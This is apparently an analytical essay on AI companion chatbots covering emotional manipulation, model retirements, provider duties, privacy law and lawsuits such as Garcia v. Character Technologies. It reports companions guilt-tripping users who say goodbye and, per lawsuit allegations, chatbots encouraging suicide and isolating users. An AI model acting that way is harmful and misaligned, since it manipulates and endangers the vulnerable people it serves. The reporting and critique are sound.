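Researchers can test whether a chatbot tries to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers examined the companion's reply. In 37% of 1,200 goodbyes, the companion used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at a secret or a selfie. In one, the companion role-played grabbing the user's wrist.

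The team tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased how much people used the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, measured in time, messages or words. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple may mean only a short delay. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good and to criticise it to others, so a provider that uses them may lose customers.

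In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) suggests that guilt works because people turn to an attachment figure for comfort but also feel a duty to care for someone who seems distressed. A companion that acts hurt when the user leaves appeals to both motives. De Freitas would keep the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and an empathetic manner, and remove feigned distress, guilt appeals and abrupt updates.

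The audit doesn't prove that any company wrote these replies on purpose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could learn possessive behaviour from jealous lovers in fiction and online forums, as well as from training that rewards long sessions. The provider can find and remove such replies wherever they come from.

Suppose each of the example companion's million weekly users has five conversations a week. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in about 12% of conversations on two recent chatbots. At that rate, users would say goodbye 600,000 times a week, and 222,000 of those goodbyes would get a manipulative reply if the audit's rate held. To check for such replies, the provider could stage 200 goodbyes with each version after every update, about as many as the audit used per app. The test should include long conversations, because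 people who have talked for longer are more likely to say goodbye.

### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, the month of Italy's order against Replika, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app without warning. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, so the change affected what many of them valued most. The companions still answered, but some users wrote that their companion's personality was gone. In March, Luka restored the old version for users who had joined before February.

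OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but on a service of ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands of people.

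De Freitas summarises a study of Reddit posts from before and after the Replika change and the release of GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, and Replika's users showed stronger signs of loss. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues compared 30 such changes and closures on 19 platforms. The company gave users no adequate information beforehand in 20 cases and offered no practical help in 22. For 19 of the events, the team ran 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments through software that detects language typical of anxiety, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%. The odds for suicidal thoughts rose by 11%, though the margin of error includes no change.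 If one post in a hundred had expressed such thoughts before, about 1.1 in a hundred would do so afterwards.

The type of change mattered more. When users lost something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal language immediately rose by 46% on top of any shift that followed other events. When the company offered no practical help, the odds of lonely language rose by 49% on top of any shift that followed events where it did help.

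The software can't distinguish a bad week from an illness. Because Do and colleagues mostly selected changes that had drawn complaints, the average probably looks worse than it otherwise would. The rise in stress also began to fade within the two weeks they studied. Still, the company largely decides whether to help users through a change, and this study is some of the only evidence that the decision makes a difference.

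### Notice, export and support

Therapists also retire, fall ill and move away. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association, the main US professional body in the field, requires psychologists to plan for such interruptions. Under the 2017 version, a psychologist ending therapy must normally prepare the patient for this and suggest other providers where appropriate. A clinician who drops a patient in need of care without reasonable notice can be sued for *abandonment*. Doctors often give 30 days' notice.

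The comparison has limits. A therapist works towards the day when the patient no longer needs therapy, whereas a companion app has no such goal, and no other app can take over a user's companion as a colleague takes over a patient. But the reason for the therapist's duty also applies to a provider, because someone who has encouraged another person's reliance can hurt them by withdrawing suddenly. For a companion chatbot, the duty could take this form:

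- Tell users in the app at least 30 days before a closure or a major change what will happen and when. Soulmate, a companion service that closed, gave about a week. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among the most attached users.
- Let users download their conversations, the stored memories and the persona's instructions, with safeguards for what they have confided. Inflection offered an export of conversations when it turned its chatbot Pi towards business customers. Many Soulmate users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, which such files would make easier.
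- Keep the old model available alongside the new one for a while.
- Offer refunds, a chance to say goodbye, and a person to contact for users who take the change badly.

Thirty days is too long if the chatbot is hurting people. Under the APA's code, a psychologist may likewise stop at once if a patient threatens them, and must stop if the therapy is doing harm. People mourned GPT-4o, but in tests by Moore and colleagues it reinforced delusions far more often than GPT-5.4 did. Continued access therefore comforted some users and put others at risk. A provider in this position could move the persona and its memories to the safer model, and withdraw the old model first from users who show signs of delusion.

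A bankrupt company can't pay for any of this. Embodied, which made a companion robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round failed. It released software called OpenMoxie to preserve the robot's basic functions. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep the necessary servers running, or a contract requiring the company to publish its code. These ideas are untested, but a provider could at least set aside enough money to keep the service running through a month's notice.

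Knox and colleagues are also concerned about relationships that never end. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to their companion if they could no longer talk to it. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up and left home if their owners looked after them well. A companion could also become more independent over time, so that a user could leave it without guilt.

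### What kind of duty is it?

The APA's code offers the strictest model. Its general principles say that psychologists should benefit the people they work with, avoid harming them, and deserve their trust. Its rules forbid psychologists to exploit patients or have sex with them, and require them to end therapy that no longer helps. The code binds psychologists, not software companies, but a provider that calls its chatbot a therapist gives users reason to expect this kind of conduct. Vecchione and colleagues note that general-purpose chatbots can seem just as understanding, even though no one has accepted a professional's obligations.

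The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a less demanding duty. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin argues that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about them and have to trust them. He calls these companies *information fiduciaries* and argues that they should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still make money from users' data, but they could not win users' trust and then use it against them, as con artists do. The theory predates today's companion chatbots but fits them well, since a company whose chatbot has learned that a user is lonely is in a good position to exploit that loneliness.

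Fraser and colleagues think the problem goes beyond any single betrayal. A company that sells companionship controls part of its users' emotional lives and profits from long conversations, while families and public services bear much of the burden when someone becomes isolated. They compare this to pollution. Under what they call *relational accountability*, a provider would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, which would require more than completing a checklist. It would have to consider how the relationship develops over months, as well as what the chatbot writes in any one reply.

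Companies would object that they can't comply with a duty nobody has defined. Britain set out to impose a broad duty of care on online platforms but, under this kind of pressure, ended up with specific rules. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge not having worked out the details, but they expect established ideas such as reasonableness to set limits. This is a fair answer, since negligence law has long required people to take reasonable care without listing every precaution. Published examples from regulators would also help, and Colorado's attorney general has begun to provide them.

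### Shareholders, free choice and lonely users

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's theory in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company already owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns more when users stay longer, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen argue that doctors have no such constant conflict of interest with their patients. They also fear that talk of loyalty distracts from stronger remedies, such as restricting the business model or breaking up dominant firms.

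Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first, as a duty not to pollute does. That deals with the formal conflict, but a company that earns more the longer people use its app will still look for ways to keep them there that no court has yet called disloyal. A provider can reduce this incentive by charging a flat fee and by not rewarding staff for the time users spend in the app. It can also choose a different legal form. The company behind Flourish, a wellness chatbot, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

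A second objection is that adults are free to choose their relationships, including ones that others find odd. Fraser and colleagues accept much of this, and cite research against the stereotype of users as socially deficient. But giving users notice, export and an easy exit helps them leave an AI partner without stopping anyone from having one. Freedom to choose a relationship is worth little if leaving is hard.

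Users may also have less choice than they appear to. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of them for up to six months. Most had started with work or study and gradually moved on to personal matters. One could not afford $200 for therapy, and another wanted a person to talk to but had nobody. These users knew the risks and continued because the alternatives were worse. Their lack of better options is a good reason to protect them from exploitation and an equally good reason to let them keep using the chatbot, since a ban would not get them a therapist.

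Lonely users report benefits. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Nobody can verify such reports, but dismissing them would be wrong.

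These benefits are a reason not to ban companions or make them cold, but they don't justify manipulating users who try to say goodbye, because the relief came mainly from feeling heard. If a companion is keeping someone alive, its provider has even more reason not to withdraw it abruptly.

### The example chatbot

Suppose that the example chatbot's provider makes or allows the following design choices. The table shows how each would fare if the provider had to meet the standard in full:

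| Design choice | APA's code | Balkin's information fiduciary | Relational accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleads with users who say goodbye | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Selects updates that make users stay longer | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Replaces the model overnight | Fails, except in an emergency | Passes, unless the provider promised continuity | Fails, except in an emergency |
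| Offers no export of memories | Probably fails | Unclear | Fails |
| Never encourages a heavy user to see other people | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| Lets adults create a romantic persona | Fails | Passes | Passes, if the provider watches for isolation |

All four versions should meet Balkin's standard, because even the general assistant remembers what people tell it, and some users will gradually start confiding in it. State laws limit some manipulative techniques, but mostly for minors, so the provider would largely have to adopt the standard voluntarily for adults.

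The companion should also meet the standard of relational accountability, since it is described as offering a relationship. It can do this without lecturing users about their social lives. If someone who has talked to it for four hours a day all month mentions an invitation from a friend, it could encourage her to go and wish her a good evening. The stress coach needs to do less of this because it is described as taking five minutes a day, but the provider should notice if people start spending hours with it.

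The therapist version should follow the APA's code as far as software can. Users can currently write their own instructions for the chatbot's character, so a patient could turn the therapist into a lover. The provider should remove that option from the therapist version, but can reasonably keep it in the companion version for adults.

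## Handling what users confide

The APA's code also requires psychologists to keep their patients' confidences. Users usually have much less protection than patients when they confide in a companion that invites them to "share your secrets" or in an "AI therapist". Both descriptions suggest the same discretion a psychologist owes, "AI therapist" more strongly.

### Confidentiality and privilege

Confidentiality is a therapist's duty not to reveal what a patient says. A licensing board can discipline a therapist who breaks it, and the patient can often sue. The duty has exceptions, such as suspected child abuse. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist must also take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Many other states have adopted versions of this rule.

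*Privilege* lets patients keep their conversations with a therapist out of court. Without it, a judge can normally compel anyone to give relevant evidence, including people who have promised to keep a secret. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man killed by a police officer wanted the notes from her later sessions with a clinical social worker. The Supreme Court held that the notes were privileged because therapy depends on patients speaking freely.

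In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins finds four elements in every recognised privilege: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a conversation held for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. A chatbot cannot offer a human relationship, and a privacy policy that the provider can rewrite is a poor substitute for an enforceable duty of secrecy.

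In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) applied similar reasoning to legal advice. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out a defence, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them because Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose data to third parties, and that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, since it disclaims giving any.

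The last reason, which Rakoff considered the closest call, would be weaker against someone who used the therapist version of the example chatbot, because she plainly came for therapy. The other two reasons would still apply, so calling the chatbot a therapist would lead her to expect more secrecy without giving her a legal privilege.

A professional's involvement might change the result. Rakoff noted that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, the chatbot might arguably have counted as their agent. By analogy, a patient whose therapist assigns a chatbot and reads the sessions has a better claim to privilege than someone who downloads the same chatbot on their own.

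### HIPAA and the FTC's orders

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which Americans tend to associate with medical privacy, applies based on who holds the information, however intimate it is. It covers health plans, most health care providers that bill electronically, and their *business associates*, which are contractors that handle patients' data for them. If a hospital offers the example chatbot to its patients, the chatbot's provider becomes a business associate. If one of those patients downloads and pays for the same chatbot independently, HIPAA probably does not apply, even to the therapist version. Even when HIPAA applies, it permits disclosure under a court order or to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

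A provider that HIPAA does not cover must still keep its promises. BetterHelp, an online service that matches people with human counsellors, asked new customers about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. It promised to use their health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. For example, it had Facebook use the addresses of people who had previously been in therapy to find similar people, which helped bring in tens of thousands of paying users.

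In 2023 the FTC finalised an order under which BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds and may no longer share health data for advertising. The company must also get customers' clear agreement before it gives their personal information to certain outside companies for any purpose. BetterHelp called such sharing an "industry-standard practice", according to Healthcare Dive. Even if other companies did the same, that does not answer the charge that BetterHelp had promised not to.

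Cerebral, which provides mental health care online, agreed to a similar order in 2024. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on its website and apps had sent sensitive data about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok. Cerebral had also mailed more than 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Bans Health Information for Advertising* (2024), the company had advertised its service as "confidential" and claimed to comply with HIPAA, but had disclosed its data sharing only in dense privacy policies. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million, but about $5.1 million was to refund customers who had struggled to cancel, not to compensate people for the exposed data.

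Both cases concerned services with human clinicians, but the FTC's reasoning applies equally to a chatbot. The therapist version of the example chatbot asks at sign-up whether a doctor has diagnosed the user with depression. If the provider promised privacy and a tracking tool then passed the answers to an advertising network, the provider would be repeating BetterHelp's conduct. Even the provider's list of customer email addresses is sensitive, because using "an AI therapist for depression" suggests a diagnosis, while using a general assistant does not.

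### State laws on health data

Some states protect health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers information that identifies a person's mental or physical health, including what software infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect or share such data beyond what is necessary for the service the person requested, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. People can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't allow private suits. Using a message to reply to it is clearly necessary for a chatbot service, but training the next model on it is much harder to justify as necessary, so the provider should get consent before doing so.

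In California, how a chatbot is described can create a duty of medical confidentiality. Since 2023, the state's medical privacy law has treated an app as a health care provider if it is marketed as facilitating mental health services and uses people's mental health information for that purpose. This covers a chatbot marketed as a therapist but probably not one marketed as a companion, even if users confide the same things to both.

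Utah's rules apply to chatbots that offer therapy or help with mental health conditions. The supplier may not sell or share with any third party a user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. The exceptions are health information that a health care provider requests with the user's consent, that the user asks the supplier to send to a health plan, or that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work. When sharing with a contractor, the supplier and the contractor must both follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if HIPAA covered them. The limits on sharing, together with the state's ban on using conversations to target advertisements, prohibit BetterHelp's kind of advertising even if the company has not promised privacy.

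### Health data in Europe

Under the GDPR, protection depends more on the kind of information than on the kind of company holding it. Health data is a special category that a company may not use unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this category broadly, and held in 2024 that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. A message such as "I've been depressed since the divorce" is a clearer case, whether the user sends it to a therapist, a companion or a general assistant.

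A provider without clinicians cannot use the exception for health care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, so it will usually need *explicit consent*. This means that the user expressly agrees to a specific use after learning what it involves. Typing a confession into a chat box is not enough. The provider must ask separately about each purpose, such as holding the conversation or training a model, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

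Consent must also be freely given, and a provider that told attached users to allow training or lose their companion would have difficulty showing that it was. Users cannot consent for the people they talk about. Someone who describes her mother's dementia discloses her mother's health data as well as her own worries, which is a good reason to keep such details out of training. Italy's action against Replika's maker has shown that regulators will examine the legal basis for each use of personal data.

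### Demands for chat logs

None of these privacy laws guarantees that a conversation will stay out of court. The largest demand so far came from The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI over copyright and had no interest in any particular user. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to preserve chats as possible evidence. Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered even temporary chats, which OpenAI would normally have deleted after 30 days. The order ended that September.

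The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them were unrelated to the case. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the court: the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order on how the parties may use the logs. Removing names gives less protection to someone who spent a month describing her family, job and illness than to someone who asked for a recipe.

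Individual users' chats also reach court. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenager had sued social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, and the companies' lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT on the public record. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny share of its users, but police often get chats by asking people to unlock their phones instead.

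On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of conversations between ChatGPT and the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and the company wanted the logs sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on weapons and explosives. She also found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Another company might persuade another court that it does.

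A provider cannot hand over data it no longer has. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, makes this point about OpenAI and argues that a company that cared about privacy would collect and keep less. Keeping less is harder with a companion chatbot, since memory is part of the product. But the provider could keep a short list of facts the user has approved and delete the conversations they came from.

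### Altman's case for an AI privilege

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that people now take to AI the sensitive questions they would take to a doctor or lawyer, and that the law should give those conversations the same protection. Altman would allow exceptions for the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB2410*, a 2026 bill, would let communications with AI count as privileged.

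The best argument for extending privilege to chatbot conversations is fairness. Someone who can pay for a therapist gets the privilege, while someone who confides the same thoughts to a chatbot because she cannot afford a therapist does not. In Vecchione and colleagues' study, people who used chatbots for support said they expected privacy that the law does not give them.

Robbins accepts the concern but opposes a privilege, arguing that it would mainly protect providers from scrutiny and that people could hide ordinary evidence by passing it through a chatbot. Providers might also advertise a "confidential therapist" and draw people away from human care. People already confide in chatbots without a privilege, and there is no evidence that they need one to do so. Robbins would instead have legislatures limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations and what they do with them, and let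 judges control access in serious cases.

The Tumbler Ridge litigation supports the first objection, because the defendant in that case invoked privacy against the victims. A privilege that belonged to the user, as a patient's does, would reduce this problem, but it could still keep evidence from people the user had injured. Robbins's alternative seems better for now, because it would protect every user from misuse of their data, including the great majority who never go to court.

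OpenAI's legal position also weakens Altman's appeal. In August 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI can consistently defend itself under current law while asking for a better one, but it could also offer its users better terms without waiting for a legislature.

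### Reading messages to keep people safe

A crisis protocol requires software to read what people write, and an alert discloses it to someone else. According to an article summarised by PYMNTS, detecting mental health risks often means processing sensitive inferences about health, which can conflict with rules on consent and on collecting as little data as possible. In 2027, Washington will have both a law requiring crisis protocols and privacy rules of this kind. A provider there can argue that detection is necessary to offer a chatbot lawfully, but that argument does not cover using the resulting risk scores for marketing.

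Utah's statute bans suppliers from sharing what users confide, and its exceptions do not mention emergencies, so a supplier that warned a user's sister about a suicide plan might break the law. Yet the supplier can use the state's affirmative defence only if it has a policy for responding to acute danger. A court would probably not punish a sensible warning, but the legislature should add an exception for emergencies.

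European law permits the use of health data to save a life if the person is incapable of consenting, but many suicidal people are capable of it. The safest course is to ask for consent when the user signs up and is thinking clearly, as OpenAI does with its optional trusted contact.

Companies can fail to report a real danger or raise a false alarm. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to murder his ex-girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the shooter's account eight months before the attack without telling the police, and Altman later apologised. These cases make more reporting look attractive, partly because false alarms rarely become news. If reviewers read every alert from the detector assumed earlier for the example chatbot, they would see the private messages of about 10,000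 people a week who were in no danger.

A therapist who breaks a confidence knows the patient and answers to a licensing board. A chatbot provider can exercise some of a therapist's restraint by showing reviewers only the messages they need, deleting mistaken alerts, and keeping safety records away from its advertising and training teams. It should not promise that nobody will ever read the conversations.

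### What the example chatbot should tell its users

Suppose that the provider deletes conversations within 30 days of a user's request and sends each message to an outside company that runs the language model. It also has people review possible emergencies, using clinicians for the therapist version. Its notices could then read:

| Subject | Companion | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | "We keep your chats and memories until you delete them, and for up to 30 days afterwards. A court can make us keep them longer." | "We keep your sessions, symptom scores and safety notes until you delete them, and for up to 30 days afterwards. A court or health regulations can make us keep them longer." |
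| Training | "We train our AI on your chats only if you switch this on. Your companion works the same either way." | "We train our AI on your sessions only if you sign a separate consent. Refusing does not affect your treatment." |
| Human review | "Software checks every chat for signs of danger. A trained reviewer may read the ones it flags." | "Software checks every session for signs of danger. A clinician may read the ones it flags and contact you." |
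| Disclosure | "Another company runs our AI and receives your messages. In an emergency we may alert your trusted contact or emergency services. A court can order us to hand over your chats." | "Another company runs our AI and receives your messages. In an emergency we may alert your trusted contact or emergency services. This program is not a human therapist, and a court may order us to hand over your sessions." |

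In Europe, the GDPR requires providers to disclose most of this information, including how long they keep data and who receives it. In the United States, the duties vary by state, but a provider that invites users to confide and hides these facts in its terms risks the kind of case the FTC brought against Cerebral. The notice should therefore appear before the first message. The therapist version should show it before asking about depression, since the answer is health data.

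## Who is liable when a user is harmed

An injured user, or the family of one who has died, can sue the provider for negligence or for selling a defective product. So far no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, searched federal dockets and attorneys general's websites up to 25 October 2026 and found only settlements, dismissals and pending cases. That search did not cover California's state courts, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are, but press reports from early December mention no verdict there either.

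### The steps of a negligence claim

The provider's description of its chatbot can affect every step of a negligence claim: duty, breach, causation and damage.

A company whose activity creates a foreseeable risk generally owes a duty to the people it puts at risk. But courts seldom require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless the two have a special relationship, such as that between a hospital and a patient in its custody. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man who had killed himself argued that the pastors who counselled him should have sent him to a psychiatrist. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. A provider that described its chatbot as a companion or a stress coach could rely on this decision more easily than one that called its chatbot a therapist.

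A company can also take on a duty by promising help. Under the rule on *voluntary undertakings*, someone who offers a service to protect another person must perform it with reasonable care if people rely on it. If a provider advertises that its chatbot detects suicidal thoughts and alerts a relative, a user's family may rely on the alerts and watch her less closely. A court might dismiss a much vaguer promise, such as "Always there for you", as sales talk.

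A court decides whether the provider breached its duty by asking what a reasonably careful company would have done. But it may hold people who present themselves as professionals to a professional's standard. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor who gave medical treatment without a licence had to meet the standard of licensed practitioners. A user's lawyer could argue by analogy that an "AI therapist" must ask about suicidal plans, as a competent therapist would. The provider would answer that it should be compared with other careful software companies. No court appears to have judged a chatbot by a therapist's standard.

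A description can also help cause the harm, for instance if a man stopped looking for a psychiatrist because a company advertised its app as proven treatment. Courts restrict negligence claims when the only damage is emotional distress, so someone who grieves for a companion that the company has shut down probably has no claim.

### Defective products and missing warnings

Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. How a chatbot is described matters more under the first test than the second, because people expect an AI therapist to recognise a suicidal crisis but may not expect it of a program for writing emails. Under the second test, a jury would compare the chatbot with a safer alternative, such as the same model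 with a crisis protocol.

A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn of a danger. A seller could warn, for example, that a chatbot's safeguards may weaken in long conversations, which OpenAI acknowledged about ChatGPT in August 2025. The claimant has to show that the warning would have changed what happened, which is difficult if she never read the warnings she was given.

Sellers can be liable for false statements of fact about a product, even if they believed them. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a golf practice device came with the promise that it was completely safe and the ball would not hit the player. The ball hit a 13-year-old boy and damaged his brain, and California's Supreme Court held the seller liable. The therapist version's claim to offer "proven" sessions is similarly definite.

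### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling on a chatbot so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The court had to assume her allegations were true when deciding whether the case could continue, so the facts below are allegations.

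Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children of twelve and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also to others, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist". Within months he had become withdrawn, left his school's junior basketball team and begun paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen character. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. His parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could come home to her right now. "Please do my sweet king", it replied. He died shortly afterwards.

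The company had marketed its product as "AI that feels alive", according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supported the suit. Garcia's complaint also described characters that stuttered, appeared to be typing and insisted they were real people.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed:

| Argument | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The company owed a duty because it released an app whose risks it could foresee and control | Accepted |
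| The company owed a duty because its control over the app resembled custody of a patient | Not accepted, because Garcia cited no authority for it |
| The app is a product | Accepted for defects in the app, but not for the ideas it expresses |
| The company failed to warn of the dangers | Allowed to proceed |
| The company deceived users about whether characters were real | Allowed to proceed |
| The company intentionally inflicted emotional distress | Dismissed |

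The ruling on duty helps future claimants considerably because it required neither a special relationship nor a professional title. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks, partly because Google staff had warned that people read too much meaning into a language model's words. In considering whether the app was a product, the judge pointed to design choices such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report harmful content. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

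Garcia's deception claim survived because Sewell allegedly believed the characters were real. The therapist characters mattered less. Conway accepted that presenting characters as mental health professionals could be deceptive, but noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed they were licensed. A future claimant who relies on the word "therapist" should therefore say what the user understood by it and did as a result.

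The judge also kept Google in the case, holding that it could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology and helped integrate it. A company that supplies a chatbot's language model could face the same argument, though one that only sells access to a general model does much less than Garcia alleged Google did.

### The settlement and the bankruptcy

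The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. On 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case *with prejudice*, so they cannot bring it again. Moen reports that the settlement's terms are not on the docket. Three other families' suits against the company also ended in settlements and dismissals that month. A filing in the New York case describes a "global settlement" with many claimants, which a California court had approved in July. The settlements did not determine fault, and no jury considered whether the app caused Sewell's death.

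Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganise or sell its business while a court holds off most creditors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If creditors had only that bid to share, they would receive at most 40 cents on the dollar on average, before deducting the costs of the case.

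Anyone harmed by the app who has not settled may therefore win a claim and still collect little. This gives claimants a strong reason to also pursue Google or another solvent company, and it gives small providers a reason to buy liability insurance before they offer an AI friend to many people.

### Raine and the other suits

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August in San Francisco. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. According to their complaint, it discouraged him from confiding in his mother, discussed suicide methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm before he died.

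OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer of November 2025, the company said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he broke its terms by using the service without a parent's consent, discussing self-harm and getting around its safeguards. The parties dispute what the logs show as a whole, and there appears to be no verdict yet.

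In February 2026 a California court in San Francisco coordinated twelve similar cases against OpenAI before one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. One case concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) lists the legal theories in his case, which include negligent design, failure to warn and unlicensed psychotherapy "by design". The psychotherapy claim would treat what ChatGPT does as therapy, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

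Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, the same day that eight states sued under consumer law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawyers expect the private suits to join the coordinated cases. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib.

In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. A state case concerns the killing of his mother. OpenAI asked the federal court to pause or dismiss the federal case because the two overlap. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April 2026. The ruling concerned which court should act and did not decide liability.

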